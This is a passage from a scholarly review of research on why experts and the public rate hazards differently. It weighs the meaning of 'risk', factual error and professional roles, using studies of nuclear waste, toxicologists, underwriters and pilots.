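Howard Margolis, who studied public policy at the University of Chicago, also thought that experts and laypeople mean much the same by "danger", but he explained their conflicts differently. His *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition* (1997) starts from a published list of 19 factors that raise public concern, such as dread, unfamiliarity and lack of trust. Expected harm isn't on the list. Yet when people are asked why they worry about a chemical, he says, they first answer that it's dangerous, meaning that it might kill people or give them cancer. They bring up trust only when someone asks why they don't believe the experts.

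Margolis therefore suspected that many of the 19 factors are effects of worry, not causes of it. In 1986 a truck carrying low-level nuclear waste took a wrong turn in New York and got stuck under an overpass. Nobody was hurt and nothing leaked, but the incident got intense local coverage that a truckload of furniture would not have received. People already feared nuclear waste, so the accident became news, and the coverage gave them another reason to fear it.

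He makes a similar point about voluntariness. Nobody chooses to share the road with drunk drivers, who kill far more people than pesticide residues plausibly do, yet people tend to see driving as a voluntary risk and eating pesticides as an involuntary one. He compares using dread to explain people's concern about a risk to explaining why some marriages last by saying that the couple has a happy home.

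This is a serious problem for reading the correlations in *Rating the Risks* as a definition. But Margolis overstates his case in saying that worry and expected deaths are "essentially uncorrelated". In the 1979 data, lay risk ratings correlated moderately with annual deaths, and laypeople's own death estimates helped predict their ratings. His claim is more plausible for radiation and chemicals, where the disputes are fiercest.

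His own explanation is that people often notice only one side of a choice. A precaution has a cost, and so does going without it. Whether people see each of these costs gives four possible reactions:

| | They notice what the precaution costs | They don't notice what it costs |
|---|---|---|
| They notice the danger | They weigh one against the other | "Better safe than sorry" |
| They don't notice the danger | "Waste not, want not" | Indifference |

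A cleanup might cost the Department of Energy a few million dollars and remove a one-in-a-million chance of cancer. Laypeople can easily imagine one person with cancer, since nearly everyone has known somebody who died of it, but they find it hard to picture what else the department might have done with a tiny fraction of its budget. So they think "better safe than sorry." Experts see the regulations pile up and may think "waste not" instead, and each side finds the other perverse.

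Margolis proposed a test. If something makes the drawbacks of a precaution obvious, laypeople's opinions should shift sharply even though they have learned nothing new about the danger. His best-known example is saccharin, which counted as a carcinogen by the usual regulatory standards. But when the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban it, the public pressed Congress hard to stop the ban.

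The example supports his theory of what people will accept, but it is weaker evidence about what they mean by "risk". People may have still thought saccharin was risky and decided they wanted it anyway, as smokers do. To find out, someone would have had to ask them to rate its risk before and after the proposed ban.

### The reply from Kahan and Slovic

Sunstein set out his view at length in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* and recommended giving more power to expert agencies that use cost-benefit analysis and are partly insulated from politics. Slovic and the law professor Dan Kahan objected. In a blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), Kahan contrasted two existing models of how people judge risk. In the "rational weigher" model, people as a whole and over time handle risk information in a way that maximizes their expected utility. In the "irrational weigher" model, which Kahan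 attributed to Sunstein, they try to do this but systematically fail.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, proposed a third model, the "cultural evaluator". They argued that people form beliefs about risk that fit and reinforce their worldview. For example, someone who distrusts big business may readily believe that reactors are dangerous, while someone who admires industry may readily believe that they're safe. They claimed that their model explains better than Sunstein's why individuals differ so much, why experts disagree with one another, and why political fights about risk are so bitter.

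The first point is fair. People who all use the same faulty shortcuts would be likely to make roughly the same mistakes, as the students and League members did with causes of death. But the lay groups of 1979 agreed much less about nuclear power.

Sunstein answered that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality. People pick up beliefs from those around them, he argued, and a false belief about reactors is still false even if their friends share it. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) replied that worldviews pervade the judgments of experts as well as the public, and that a real commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing the public's judgments as errors.

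Much of this argument is about who should make policy, where the two sides disagree sharply. They disagree less about how respondents think. Both hold that people have different beliefs about how dangerous things are, and neither position requires anyone to have a special definition of "risk". So although Slovic did more than anyone to popularize the different-meanings view, the theory he defended here fits largely within the attitudes-and-roles view.

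### Sjöberg on attitudes and responsibility

Sjöberg offers the most developed version of that view. He thinks the psychometric researchers overestimated their success because they worked with group averages. For individuals, he says, the standard characteristics explain only about 20% of the variation in perceived risk, compared with the 60% or more that the averages suggested. He also suspects, like Margolis, that people dread things because they think they are risky.

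In Sjöberg's Swedish surveys, other attitudes explained more of the variation, such as the feeling that a technology tampers with nature. Trust in authorities mattered less than many researchers had assumed, typically explaining about 10%. Interviews by Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg in two Swedish towns that had voted against feasibility studies for a nuclear waste site suggest why. Some residents didn't really distrust the industry or its experts, but still didn't want the waste. Sjöberg came to think that they doubted science more than they doubted scientists. A person can believe that the engineers are honest and competent but that nobody knows what will happen to the waste in 10,000 years.

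He was less persuaded by the cultural explanation. In 2002 he wrote that the data gave only "the most flimsy support" to the theory of Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky, which Kahan's work builds on. His comment predates *Fear of Democracy*, so it doesn't address Kahan's own evidence.

Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, argues that experts' risk perception has the same structure and level as the public's, except for risks they are responsible for managing, which they rate drastically lower. "Structure" means the way ratings go together. For example, if both laypeople and experts who think a technology unnatural also tend to rate it as risky, the two groups have a similar structure even if one gives lower scores throughout.

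He supports this with surveys of specialists, whom he considers a better test than the 15 risk assessors of 1979, since no one could have been an expert on all 30 hazards they rated. Swedish experts in nuclear technology rated the risks of nuclear power much lower than the public did, but rated radon about the same as the public did. Food experts rated some food risks much lower than the public did, but agreed with the public about food risks that were not their responsibility.

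The different-meanings view has trouble explaining why experts give lower risk scores only to hazards in their own field. A person's definition of "risk" should stay the same throughout a questionnaire. If nuclear engineers give low scores because they take "risk" to mean expected annual fatalities, they should use that meaning for hazards outside their field too.

However, the radon result is less decisive than it looks. Radon kills people one at a time, in similar numbers every year, so it has little catastrophic potential. An engineer who counts expected deaths and a layperson who also worries about catastrophe could easily give radon the same score but disagree about reactors, because reactors can have disasters. The food results are harder to explain this way, because few food risks involve sudden disasters on that scale.

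### Promoters, protectors and toxicologists

Experts "responsible for managing" a risk can have very different jobs. Sjöberg distinguishes experts who promote a technology from experts who protect the public. An engineer who designs reactors is a promoter, while a doctor who warns people about alcohol is a protector and has no obvious reason to play the danger down. A safety inspector at a nuclear plant shares responsibility for managing the risk, but her job is to protect people from it. If responsibility itself lowers risk ratings, hers should be low, but if a stake in the technology's success lowers them, hers should be closer to the public's.

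Sjöberg has several explanations for promoters' low ratings. People who are frightened of radiation may not become nuclear engineers. Those who become nuclear engineers spend their careers among colleagues who think the work is safe. They may also feel in control of the hazard, and Sjöberg finds that control matters a great deal to laypeople as well. Most people rate a risk as smaller for themselves than for others, and the difference is largest for hazards they think they can control, such as smoking, and small for nuclear power.

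His list also includes different definitions of risk. Some people define risk mainly by probability and others mainly by consequences, and Drottz-Sjöberg found in her 1991 thesis that those who stress consequences tend to give higher ratings. Sjöberg's later work supported this. If experts lean toward probability and laypeople toward consequences, part of the gap comes from meaning. So the attitudes-and-roles view, at least as its main defender holds it, doesn't completely exclude its rival. But different definitions can't explain the whole gap because, as noted above, they should affect ratings of radon and unfamiliar food risks as well as risks in the expert's own field.

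Comparing experts with one another makes it easier to isolate the influence of a job, because they have similar training. *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), by Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Slovic, surveyed the public and members of the Society of Toxicology, the American professional association. Toxicologists who worked in industry saw less risk from chemicals than those in universities or government. The toxicologists were also sharply divided over a basic question in their field, whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effects on people. When the evidence leaves so much to judgment, attitudes can easily influence the answer.

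Ignorance can't easily explain these differences, since all of these respondents were specialists, and a toxicologist has no obvious reason to redefine "risk" on joining a chemical company. But the survey can't show that the job changed anyone's mind. Toxicologists who already thought chemicals fairly safe may have been more willing to work for the companies that make them, and industry scientists may know more about how their own plants limit exposure. We also can't tell from the gap alone who is biased, since academics and regulators have their own reasons to look for problems.

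### What each view predicts

Three kinds of comparison would help separate the views. Researchers could replace "How risky is nuclear power?" with a question about one definite quantity, such as expected annual fatalities including rare accidents. They could give everyone the same figures for deaths and probabilities, and check that people believe them. Lichtenstein and colleagues tried warning people about bias, which is not the same thing. Researchers could also compare experts who have the same training but different employers.

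| | Different-meanings view | Factual-error view | Attitudes-and-roles view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question names one definite quantity | The gap mostly closes, because both groups now rate the same thing | The gap remains, because laypeople still have the facts wrong | The gap remains, mainly for hazards the experts promote or manage |
| Everyone learns and accepts the same facts, but the question still says "risk" | The gap remains, because the groups still count different things | The gap mostly closes, provided people use the probabilities | The gap remains, because attitudes and roles haven't changed |
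| Experts have similar training but different employers | Little difference | Little difference | Experts whose employers promote the hazard give lower ratings |

Differences in meaning, beliefs and attitudes could each explain part of the disagreement. Suppose experts' and laypeople's ratings differ by 30 points on a 100-point scale. If naming a definite quantity in the question cuts the gap to 20, and giving everyone the same facts then cuts it to 10, meaning and belief would each account for about a third of the disagreement. Attitudes and roles could explain the last 10 points, but so could anything else the researchers did not hold constant.

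## Whether experts' ratings really follow expected deaths

On the different-meanings view, experts count only deaths when they rate risk, while laypeople count other things too. Ratings of dread and disaster give the claim about laypeople some support. The claim about experts rests almost entirely on a single correlation of .92 between annual deaths and the average ratings of 15 experts in *Rating the Risks*. If that correlation is misleading, we know much less about what experts are rating than the literature suggests.

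### Nine studies that compared the groups

In *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) revisited Rowe and Wright's 2001 review and described nine comparisons of experts and laypeople.

| Year | Experts | What they rated | Experts' ratings compared with laypeople's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 15 risk specialists of mixed backgrounds | 30 activities and technologies | Higher for 26 of the 30 |
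| 1987 | Professional analysts | Political riskiness of countries | Very similar |
| 1992 | Toxicologists | Chemicals | Generally lower |
| 1993 | Nuclear scientists | A radioactive waste repository | Generally lower |
| 1993 | Scientists in general | Nuclear waste | Generally lower |
| 1995 | Toxicologists | Chemicals, in Canada | Generally lower |
| 1997 | Aquatic scientists | Activities that could damage water environments | Generally lower |
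| 1999 | Computer scientists | The millennium bug, in the Netherlands | Generally lower |
| 2000 | Loss-prevention managers | Accidents in North Sea oil and gas production | Similar |

Seven of the nine studies found a difference, but Rowe and Wright still saw little evidence that experts judge risk differently. They argued that the differences could have come from who the experts were, for example mostly well-educated men, rather than from their expertise. Their criticism of the evidence doesn't show that experts and laypeople judge alike.

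A more basic problem for the claim about meaning is that only the 1979 researchers in the table compared anyone's ratings with actual deaths. The others mostly asked whether experts gave higher or lower scores than laypeople, and a lower score for nuclear waste could reflect a narrower definition of risk, better information or loyalty to the industry. Some of the studies weren't about deaths at all. *Perception of Ecological Risk to Water Environments* (McDaniels, Axelrod and colleagues, 1997), for example, asked aquatic scientists about harm to ecosystems.

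If experts count only deaths and laypeople add dread, experts should give lower scores than laypeople do to dreaded hazards that kill few people, and higher scores to hazards that kill many but cause little dread. A survey about nuclear waste alone can detect only the first difference. *Intuitive Toxicology* came a little closer to detecting both, because its toxicologists saw similar risks in chemicals and prescription drugs, while the public viewed chemicals negatively and the drugs positively. But the same result would be likely if the public simply had the facts about chemicals wrong.

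The choice of hazards may also have exaggerated the disagreement. Wright, Pearman and Yardley (2000), in *Risk Perception in the U.K. Oil and Gas Production Industry*, gave loss-prevention managers, other managers and students seven written scenarios of accidents in the North Sea. The loss-prevention managers did not rate the accidents as less risky overall than the other groups did, but they believed more strongly that the risks were controllable, were precisely known and posed little threat to future generations. This was nearly the reverse of the 1979 result, in which the groups agreed about such characteristics but disagreed about risk. The researchers suspected that earlier studies had found large gaps because they asked about hazards that already worried the public.

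The 1979 row looks like an exception in the other direction, with experts rating 26 of the 30 hazards higher than laypeople did, but I would not read much into that because of how the scale worked. Everyone gave the least risky item a 10, and the experts then used a much wider range of numbers. Someone who considers the least risky item almost harmless has to give everything else a high score, even if they aren't worried about it.

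### The objections to the 1979 study

The panel had only 15 experts. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) lists a geographer, an economist, a lawyer, a biologist and a government regulator of hazardous materials among them. The panel's size is a smaller problem for the .92 correlation than it sounds, because the correlation is calculated across 25 hazards rather than 15 people, and it is significantly higher than the correlation for any of the lay groups. A small panel also gives a noisier average, which would tend to lower the correlation.

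Fifteen risk assessors can't represent experts in general. Their profession often defines risk as an expectation value, so they may well have used that definition when answering the questionnaire. A toxicologist or reactor engineer is trained differently and might not have. The objection therefore weakens the inference from "these experts rated deaths" to "experts rate deaths", as well as any general claim about experts' accuracy.

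Wright and colleagues share Sjöberg's doubt that anyone could be an expert on all 30 hazards. This is a serious objection when asking whether expertise makes people more accurate, but it matters much less when asking what they mean by "risk", because people can use the word to mean annual deaths without knowing much about spray cans. If anything, their doubt makes the .92 correlation more impressive. Ratings can follow deaths that closely only if the raters know roughly how many people each hazard kills, and are rating either deaths or something that rises and falls with them, such as injuries.

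Another objection is that the instructions referred to the risk of dying across US society as a whole but did not make it clear to laypeople that mortality rates were the standard for a good answer. Respondents could therefore consider whether a hazard was voluntary or controllable, and Wright and colleagues think this may have artificially limited laypeople's measured accuracy. That seems right, and it makes the comparison of accuracy unfair. But Wright and colleagues also concede much of the view that experts and laypeople mean different things by "risk". They suggest that the experts judged the magnitude of the risk while laypeople may have judged its qualities, which is close to what Slovic's group had claimed.

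The groups may have differed in what they meant by "risk" or only in how they understood the task. Professional risk assessors may have guessed that researchers who study risk wanted something like annual deaths, and answered accordingly. The same people might use "risk" quite differently when deciding where to live.

Rowe and Wright's objection about age, gender and education applies mainly to the later studies. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a 2002 Dutch survey about the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the date changed to 2000. Among the computer experts, 93% were men and 88% were highly educated, compared with 63% and 41% of the laypeople. The experts were also ten years younger on average. If educated men give lower risk scores whatever their job, the experts' low scores are weak evidence about the effect of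 expertise, and even weaker evidence about what experts mean by "risk".

This objection is weaker against the .92 correlation. If one group gives every hazard half the score another group does, both groups' scores have the same correlation with deaths. Age or gender would have to change which hazards people rate highest to affect the correlation. That is possible, but the Active Club ranked nuclear power lower than the other lay groups did, and its ratings followed deaths no more closely than the League of Women Voters' ratings did.

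Rae and Alexander mention two more criticisms, that the researchers had not settled the "correct" values in advance and that a few items produced most of the variation. The second could matter a good deal. Suppose five hazards kill 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 people a year, and a layperson scores them 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Her ranking is perfect, but her scores have a correlation of only .76 with the raw death figures because the largest hazard dominates the calculation. An expert whose scores rise tenfold at each step would have a correlation of 1. So if the 1979 researchers used raw numbers, part of the gap between experts and laypeople may reflect how widely each group spread its scores, rather than ignorance or a different definition of risk.

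### What an average can hide

The .92 correlation is between expected deaths and the average ratings of 15 experts, so it doesn't show how each expert defined "risk." Averages are often closer to the facts than individual ratings are. If one expert overrates surgery and underrates swimming, and another does the opposite, their average may be about right for both activities.

The size of this effect depends on three things. Let *r* be the typical correlation between one judge's ratings and the death figures, *ρ* the average correlation between two judges' ratings, and *n* the number of judges. If all the judges' ratings have the same spread, the correlation between their average and the deaths is

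*R* = *r* / √[(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*]

Averaging the judges' ratings doesn't change the top of the fraction, which is the relationship with deaths. It shrinks the bottom, which is the spread of the averaged ratings relative to the spread of one judge's, because the judges' individual quirks cancel out. *R* therefore rises.

With *r* = .6, *ρ* = .4 and *n* = 15, the denominator is √(6.6/15), or about .66, and *R* is about .90. Each judge's ratings share only 36% of their variation with deaths, but the panel's average ratings share 82%. A panel could therefore produce a result very like the 1979 one even if none of its members treated risk as "synonymous with" annual fatalities. If the real experts agreed with one another more closely, say with *ρ* = .8, the .92 would imply a typical individual correlation of about .83, which fits the "synonymous" claim much better.

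Averaging also raises the lay groups' correlations with deaths, and by slightly more because those groups were larger. Forty League members with the same *r* and *ρ* as the experts would have reached .93, but they only reached .62. If we assume *ρ* = .4 for both groups, a typical League member's ratings had a correlation of about .40 with deaths, compared with .61 for a typical expert. A typical League member could have matched a typical expert only if the League members' ratings were nearly identical, with *ρ* at about .97. Averaging therefore can't by itself explain why the laypeople's correlations are lower.

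Averaging could explain more if the experts agreed with one another much less than the laypeople did. With *ρ* = .1 among the experts, a typical expert's correlation would be only .37. The experts would each have made different mistakes, which canceled out in the average, while the laypeople shared theirs. Nobody can rule this out from group averages, because the calculation needs each person's ratings.

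Averaging makes one result from 1979 more convincing, that the experts' average ratings were unrelated to dread or any of the other eight characteristics. If most of the experts had given dread a little weight, averaging would have made that easier to see. This is arguably better evidence that they left dread out than the .92 correlation is, although experts who weighed it in opposite directions could have canceled one another out.

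Averaging also inflates the relationship between perceived risk and characteristics such as dread, as Sjöberg complained. In *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) point out that most researchers who stopped averaging also changed the question, from why some hazards get higher ratings to why some people give higher ratings. Either change could explain why these researchers find a weaker relationship when they do.

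### Underwriters and students

Researchers can avoid the ambiguity of "risk" by leaving the word out. When Lichtenstein and colleagues published their study of causes of death in 1978, the psychologist James Shanteau suggested repeating it with people who had direct knowledge of these events, such as life insurance analysts. Wright and colleagues followed his suggestion in 2002, comparing life underwriters of varying experience with university students.

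Respondents estimated two kinds of probability. The marginal probability is the chance of dying from a condition, and the conditional probability is the chance of dying from it if you have it. A rare disease that kills nearly everyone who catches it has a tiny marginal probability and a very high conditional one. The chief underwriter said that estimating the conditional probability was the essence of these experts' daily work, so the task was a fair test of their expertise. For both kinds, respondents gave direct estimates and compared pairs of events, judging which was more likely to kill and how many times more likely.

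Both groups put the events in roughly the right order but overestimated the probabilities, including the marginal probabilities of almost every hazard. The students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. In the paired comparisons, the underwriters picked the deadlier event slightly more often, but the difference was not significant. They were significantly better at estimating how many times deadlier it was, for both kinds of probability, though both groups underestimated the ratios.

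So the experts had only a small advantage, and they shared the laypeople's biases. This is a problem for the factual-error view, at least for ordinary causes of death. If laypeople's ignorance explained the large gap in 1979, students should have done much worse than professionals whose job is to estimate mortality.

The result fits the different-meanings view better, because the questions named a definite quantity. But more than the wording changed, since the underwriters were different experts from the 1979 panel and judged different hazards. To isolate the effect of the word "risk", researchers would have to have the same people rate the same hazards twice, once for "risk" and once for the probability of death.

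A correlation as high as .92 is also possible when people overestimate deaths, as the underwriters did. If someone multiplied every death toll by ten, their estimates would correlate perfectly with the true numbers but be wrong for every hazard. The 1979 result is therefore evidence that the experts' ratings rose and fell with deaths, but not that the experts knew how many people died.

### Learning about events that almost never happen

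Wright and colleagues think the underwriters did no better because their job gives them little chance to learn. Trainers assess junior underwriters by how closely their judgments match those of their seniors. After that, underwriters rarely find out whether they were right. An applicant may die 20 years into a 25-year policy, too late for the underwriter who approved it to learn from the outcome.

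Weather forecasters, by contrast, learn the next day whether it rained, and they are very well calibrated. It rains on about 70% of the days when they give a 70% chance. But feedback alone isn't enough. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week and are no better than laypeople at judging how often certain hands occur, probably because they have no reason to notice. Bolger and Wright argued in 1994 that experts do well when the task resembles their normal work and that work lets them learn from data or usable feedback. In their review, experts had performed well in six studies and poorly in nine.

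This is a problem for expert judgments of catastrophe. Hazard B from earlier has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people. A specialist who watches it for 40 years has a 99.6% chance of seeing no disaster. If the true probability were ten times higher, she would still have a 96.1% chance of seeing none. So she can learn little from experience about whether the hazard causes 100 expected deaths a year or 1,000.

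Her own precautions can make learning even harder. If she has a worn valve replaced, she never finds out whether it would have failed.

Analysts try to avoid this problem by breaking a disaster into smaller failures, estimating the probability of each, and multiplying the results. Wright and colleagues warn that this magnifies any systematic error in the individual estimates. Suppose a disaster happens only if four independent safeguards all fail. If each fails one time in 10, the probability of disaster is 1 in 10,000. An analyst who thinks each fails one time in 20 will estimate 1 in 160,000, which is 16 times too low.

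Rae and Alexander are a little more hopeful. They accept that past statistics are a poor guide to major accidents, but argue that experts' judgments may deserve special weight when the experts understand the local causes well. For example, a civil engineer can calculate that a bridge is unsafe without having seen it collapse. Specialist knowledge also seems to help in medicine. *Estimating everyday risk* cites a study in which cardiologists judged patients' cardiovascular risk more accurately than general physicians did. Rae and Alexander say that all forms of expertise are weakest when there is little relevant history and the causes are poorly understood.

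For hazards like that, "expected deaths" is itself an expert judgment, as the technical estimate for nuclear power was in 1979. If some experts' ratings closely matched other experts' estimates, we would learn something about how experts use the word "risk", but very little about whether they are right.

### A later test with helicopter pilots

Thomson and colleagues compared individual experts' ratings with a record of real events. They recruited 36 experienced Turkish military pilots, with an average of 2,412 flying hours, and 28 trainees, with an average of 55. All were men who had attended the same military academy and aviation school, which answers much of Rowe and Wright's objection about background, though the experienced pilots were about 11 years older on average.

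The pilots and trainees rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident, such as power loss and birdstrikes, from 0 to 100. The researchers correlated each person's ratings with how often the incidents had occurred, then averaged the correlations. The mean was .29 for the pilots and −.04 for the trainees. Experience was clearly associated with more accurate ratings, but the pilots' mean was still far below .92.

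Part of the difference comes from whether the ratings are averaged before being correlated with the frequencies. The article also lists each group's average rating for every incident, and correlating those averages with the frequencies gives .47 for the pilots and .26 for the trainees. Averaging first makes both groups look better informed, even though the questionnaires are the same.

The pilots' ratings also seem to have reflected severity as well as frequency. Among equally common incidents, they gave higher risk ratings to those they thought more likely to injure or kill someone, with a mean correlation of .43. Thomson and colleagues concluded that pilots combine probability and consequences when they judge risk, and informal conversations with experienced pilots supported this. Vivid memories of bad accidents could also produce a similar pattern.

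These pilots had better opportunities to learn about rare events than the underwriters did. After an accident, a committee investigates and sends every unit a report that divides the blame between causes such as pilot error and faulty equipment. The trainees hear about accidents only from instructors, who may spend as much time on very rare causes as on common ones. Thomson and colleagues suggest this leads trainees to overestimate the rare ones.

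The study didn't directly test whether the pilots' ratings follow expected deaths, although a compound of probability and consequences sounds much like that. A direct test would have required multiplying the frequency of each type of incident by the average number of people it kills, then comparing the results with the ratings. The frequencies also came from a short record. The published percentages fit a total of 81 incidents, none of them lightning strikes, yet the pilots gave lightning an average score of 48.5. That score may be too high, but the lack of strikes in so few incidents doesn't show that lightning's expected deaths are zero.

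## How much of practitioners' apparent underestimation the question creates

The risk score that nuclear engineers give nuclear power depends partly on what they take the question to mean, so a low score doesn't necessarily show that they underestimate the danger of their own work. Practitioners and laypeople can give very different scores even when they agree on every fact about a hazard.

### Identical scores from different causes

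This example uses two hazards like the earlier A and B, but with new numbers. Hazard A kills exactly 1,000 people every year. Hazard B has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people and otherwise kills nobody, so its expected annual fatalities are 0.0001 × 100,000 = 10. A survey asks laypeople, and the practitioners who work on B, to rate the risk of both.

The practitioners' rating is the base-10 logarithm of expected annual fatalities, so each extra point means ten times as many deaths. A gets a 3, because 1,000 is 10³, and B gets a 1. The laypeople know the same figures but also care about the worst possible year, so they average the practitioners' rating with the logarithm of the deaths in that year. A's worst year is like any other, so they give it (3 + 3)/2 = 3. B would kill 100,000 people, or 10⁵, in its worst year, so they give it (1 + 5)/2 = 3.

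The practitioners scored B two points lower than the laypeople did, although nobody had a fact wrong. This apparent hundredfold underestimate is a measurement artifact, because the survey question did not define "risk" and respondents decided for themselves what to count.

Suppose the laypeople define risk exactly as the practitioners do but believe B's chance of disaster is 1 in 100. They think it causes 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year, so they give it a 3. Or suppose everyone has the facts right and counts the worst year, so both groups should give B a 3, but the practitioners take two points off out of loyalty to their industry.

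| Cause of the gap | Practitioners' scores | Laypeople's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Only laypeople count the worst year | A 3, B 1 | A 3, B 3 |
| Laypeople think B's disaster is 100 times likelier than it is | A 3, B 1 | A 3, B 3 |
| Practitioners mark down their own hazard | A 3, B 1 | A 3, B 3 |

A larger sample would not help, because the scores would still be the same in every row. To find out which row is true, researchers have to ask about something other than "risk", or study other hazards and practitioners.

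Some researchers deliberately leave "risk" undefined. Fromm (2005), in *Risk Denial and Neglect*, a thesis from Sjöberg's research center in Stockholm, explains that the questionnaires did not define the word, so respondents relied on whatever factors they chose. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn how people judge risk in everyday life, but it makes a practitioner's low score hard to interpret.

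### Tests that separate the causes

If the definition causes the gap, its size should depend on the hazard. Let *E* be a hazard's expected annual fatalities and *W* the deaths in its worst possible year. In the example, the laypeople's score minus the practitioners' score is

(log *E* + log *W*)/2 − log *E* = ½ log(*W*/*E*)

The gap therefore grows as the worst year gets worse relative to the average one. It is zero for A, where *W* and *E* are equal, and 2 for B, where *W*/*E* is 10,000. If B's chance of disaster fell to 1 in a million, the practitioners' score would fall by two points and the laypeople's by one, so the gap would widen to 3.

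By this formula, practitioners never give a higher score than laypeople. But survey respondents usually spread their answers over the available scale, so a researcher sees how each hazard compares with the others on the list. Practitioners give the two hazards an average score of 2, with A one point above that and B one point below. Laypeople give both hazards a 3, so neither differs from their average. Relative to the rest of the list, practitioners therefore rate A higher than laypeople do and B lower. The gap should reverse for common killers such as smoking. It should also shrink when the question names a definite quantity.

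The reversal is weaker evidence than it may seem, because laypeople tend to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, which would also produce it. A researcher who finds a reversal would have to check whether it still appears among laypeople who know how many people each hazard kills.

If practitioners' roles cause the gap, it should depend on which technology they work on. A reactor engineer should give low risk scores to reactors but not to large dams, which can also kill thousands of people at once, and a dam engineer should do the opposite.

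### The Swedish nuclear survey

The best-known case of experts who gave low scores only in their own field comes from Sweden. *Physical and Managed Risk of Nuclear Waste* (Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg, 1997) used questionnaires that 138 nuclear experts and 1,179 members of the public filled in during 1992 and 1993. About two thirds of the people approached in each group replied.

Sjöberg's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* (1996) reports that most of the experts were satisfied with Sweden's approach to nuclear waste, while very few members of the public were. Yet the experts rated non-nuclear risks at the same level as the public did, even radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes from the ground. CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018), a summary of this research for disaster planners, says that the experts gave low ratings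 to every hazard connected with nuclear technology.

The attitudes-and-roles view predicts this agreement because the experts did not manage radon. The different-meanings view also predicts it, because radon's death toll is steady and the formula above gives a gap of about zero. To separate the two views, a survey needs hazards for which they predict different results.

| | The nuclear experts manage it | Someone else manages it |
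|---|---|---|
| It can cause a disaster | Reactors: both views predict lower scores from the experts | Large dams: only the different-meanings view predicts lower scores |
| It kills steadily, if at all | Routine radiation doses to plant workers: only the attitudes-and-roles view predicts lower scores | Radon: neither view predicts lower scores |

The Swedish results offer some hints about the two useful boxes. Experts and the public agreed about the non-nuclear risks, which would count against the different-meanings view if any of those risks were potential disasters, but Sjöberg's article does not identify them. The results for nuclear waste are more informative. A repository deep in bedrock might leak slowly, but it is hard to see how it could kill 100,000 people in a day, so its catastrophic potential is much lower than a reactor's. The gap between experts and the public on nuclear waste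 was still very large. That fits the attitudes-and-roles view better, at least if catastrophe is what laypeople supposedly add to their definition of risk.

Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg's data make it hard to believe that laypeople were counting something else, such as harm to future generations, as a defender of the different-meanings view could reply. The experts thought high-level waste, which is mostly used fuel, could injure people for about 20,000 years. The public's average was 2,000 years at most. (The article gives 2,000 for the public and 500 for a sample of politicians, but also says that the politicians gave longer times than the public, so the two figures may be swapped.) Someone who shared the experts' beliefs and defined risk by how long the harm lasts would have rated the waste as more dangerous than the public did.

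Individuals also did not seem to base their ratings on the waste's lifetime. Among the public and the politicians, perceived risk was almost uncorrelated (−.07) with the number of years they gave for high-level waste.

These answers also fit poorly with the factual-error view. People thought the waste stays dangerous for only a tenth as long as it does, which made it seem less dangerous, so correcting the error would be unlikely to reassure them. Other errors made the danger seem greater. In a later survey, Swedes estimated that the Chernobyl accident had killed 300 people outright, which Sjöberg calls far higher than the official figure.

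The public also wanted a deeper repository than the experts did. Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg interpret the years as a judgment of the physical danger and the depth as a judgment of how well people will manage it. As this interpretation predicts, respondents who trusted the experts less wanted the waste deeper. But the correlations were only about −.15, so trust accounted for 2% or 3% of the variation in depth. People may also ask for a deeper repository just because it sounds safer and asking has no downside for them.

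Neither question asked for the probability of a leak or the number of people it would harm. The experts may have given low risk scores because they thought a leak was very unlikely. That would be an ordinary difference of belief, and it wouldn't be an underestimate if they were right.

In *Risk communication between experts and the public* (2007), Sjöberg reports that laypeople who support nuclear projects rate the risks about as low as experts do. These supporters have not made their own technical assessment, so he thinks they rely on trust. The different-meanings view could explain their scores only if supporters had adopted the experts' definition of risk and opponents had not. A simpler explanation is that both groups' attitudes to nuclear power influence how risky they think it is.

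### Where the gap reverses

The radon result does not hold for all experts. *The Perception Gap* (Slovic, 2012) reports that most radiation experts rate nuclear power and nuclear waste as less risky than the public does, but medical X-rays and radon as riskier. Sjöberg himself later listed radon among the hazards that experts take seriously and many laypeople ignore. The Swedish experts worked on nuclear waste, and specialists in public health or radiation protection may well see radon differently.

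Perko (2014), in *Radiation Risk Perception*, found a similar reversal in Belgium among 332 experts whose work regularly exposed them to radiation and 1,020 members of the public. The experts rated the risks of X-rays and natural radiation higher than the public did, and those of nuclear waste and nuclear accidents lower. All of these hazards involve radiation, so a general fear of radiation among laypeople, or indifference to it among experts, can't explain the pattern.

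The different-meanings view predicts this, since accidents, unlike X-rays, can be catastrophic. Slovic's own explanation in 2012 relies more on attitudes. He says people accept some radiation because they benefit from it directly, as a patient does from an X-ray, or because they trust those who manage it. Ignorance would also explain the pattern, if laypeople don't know that X-rays and radon cause cancer. Sjöberg found that experts rate drinking and smoking as riskier than the public does, and the same three explanations could apply. The reversal shows that experts don't give low scores to everything, but it is weak evidence of what they mean by "risk".

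Radon may also get low scores from the public because nobody is to blame for it. When Swedes first discussed indoor radon in the 1970s, they associated it with a type of concrete that builders had used. Sjöberg says that public concern disappeared once people learned that most indoor radon comes from natural sources. The source does not change a household's risk of lung cancer or any sensible estimate of expected deaths.

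### Whose hazard it is

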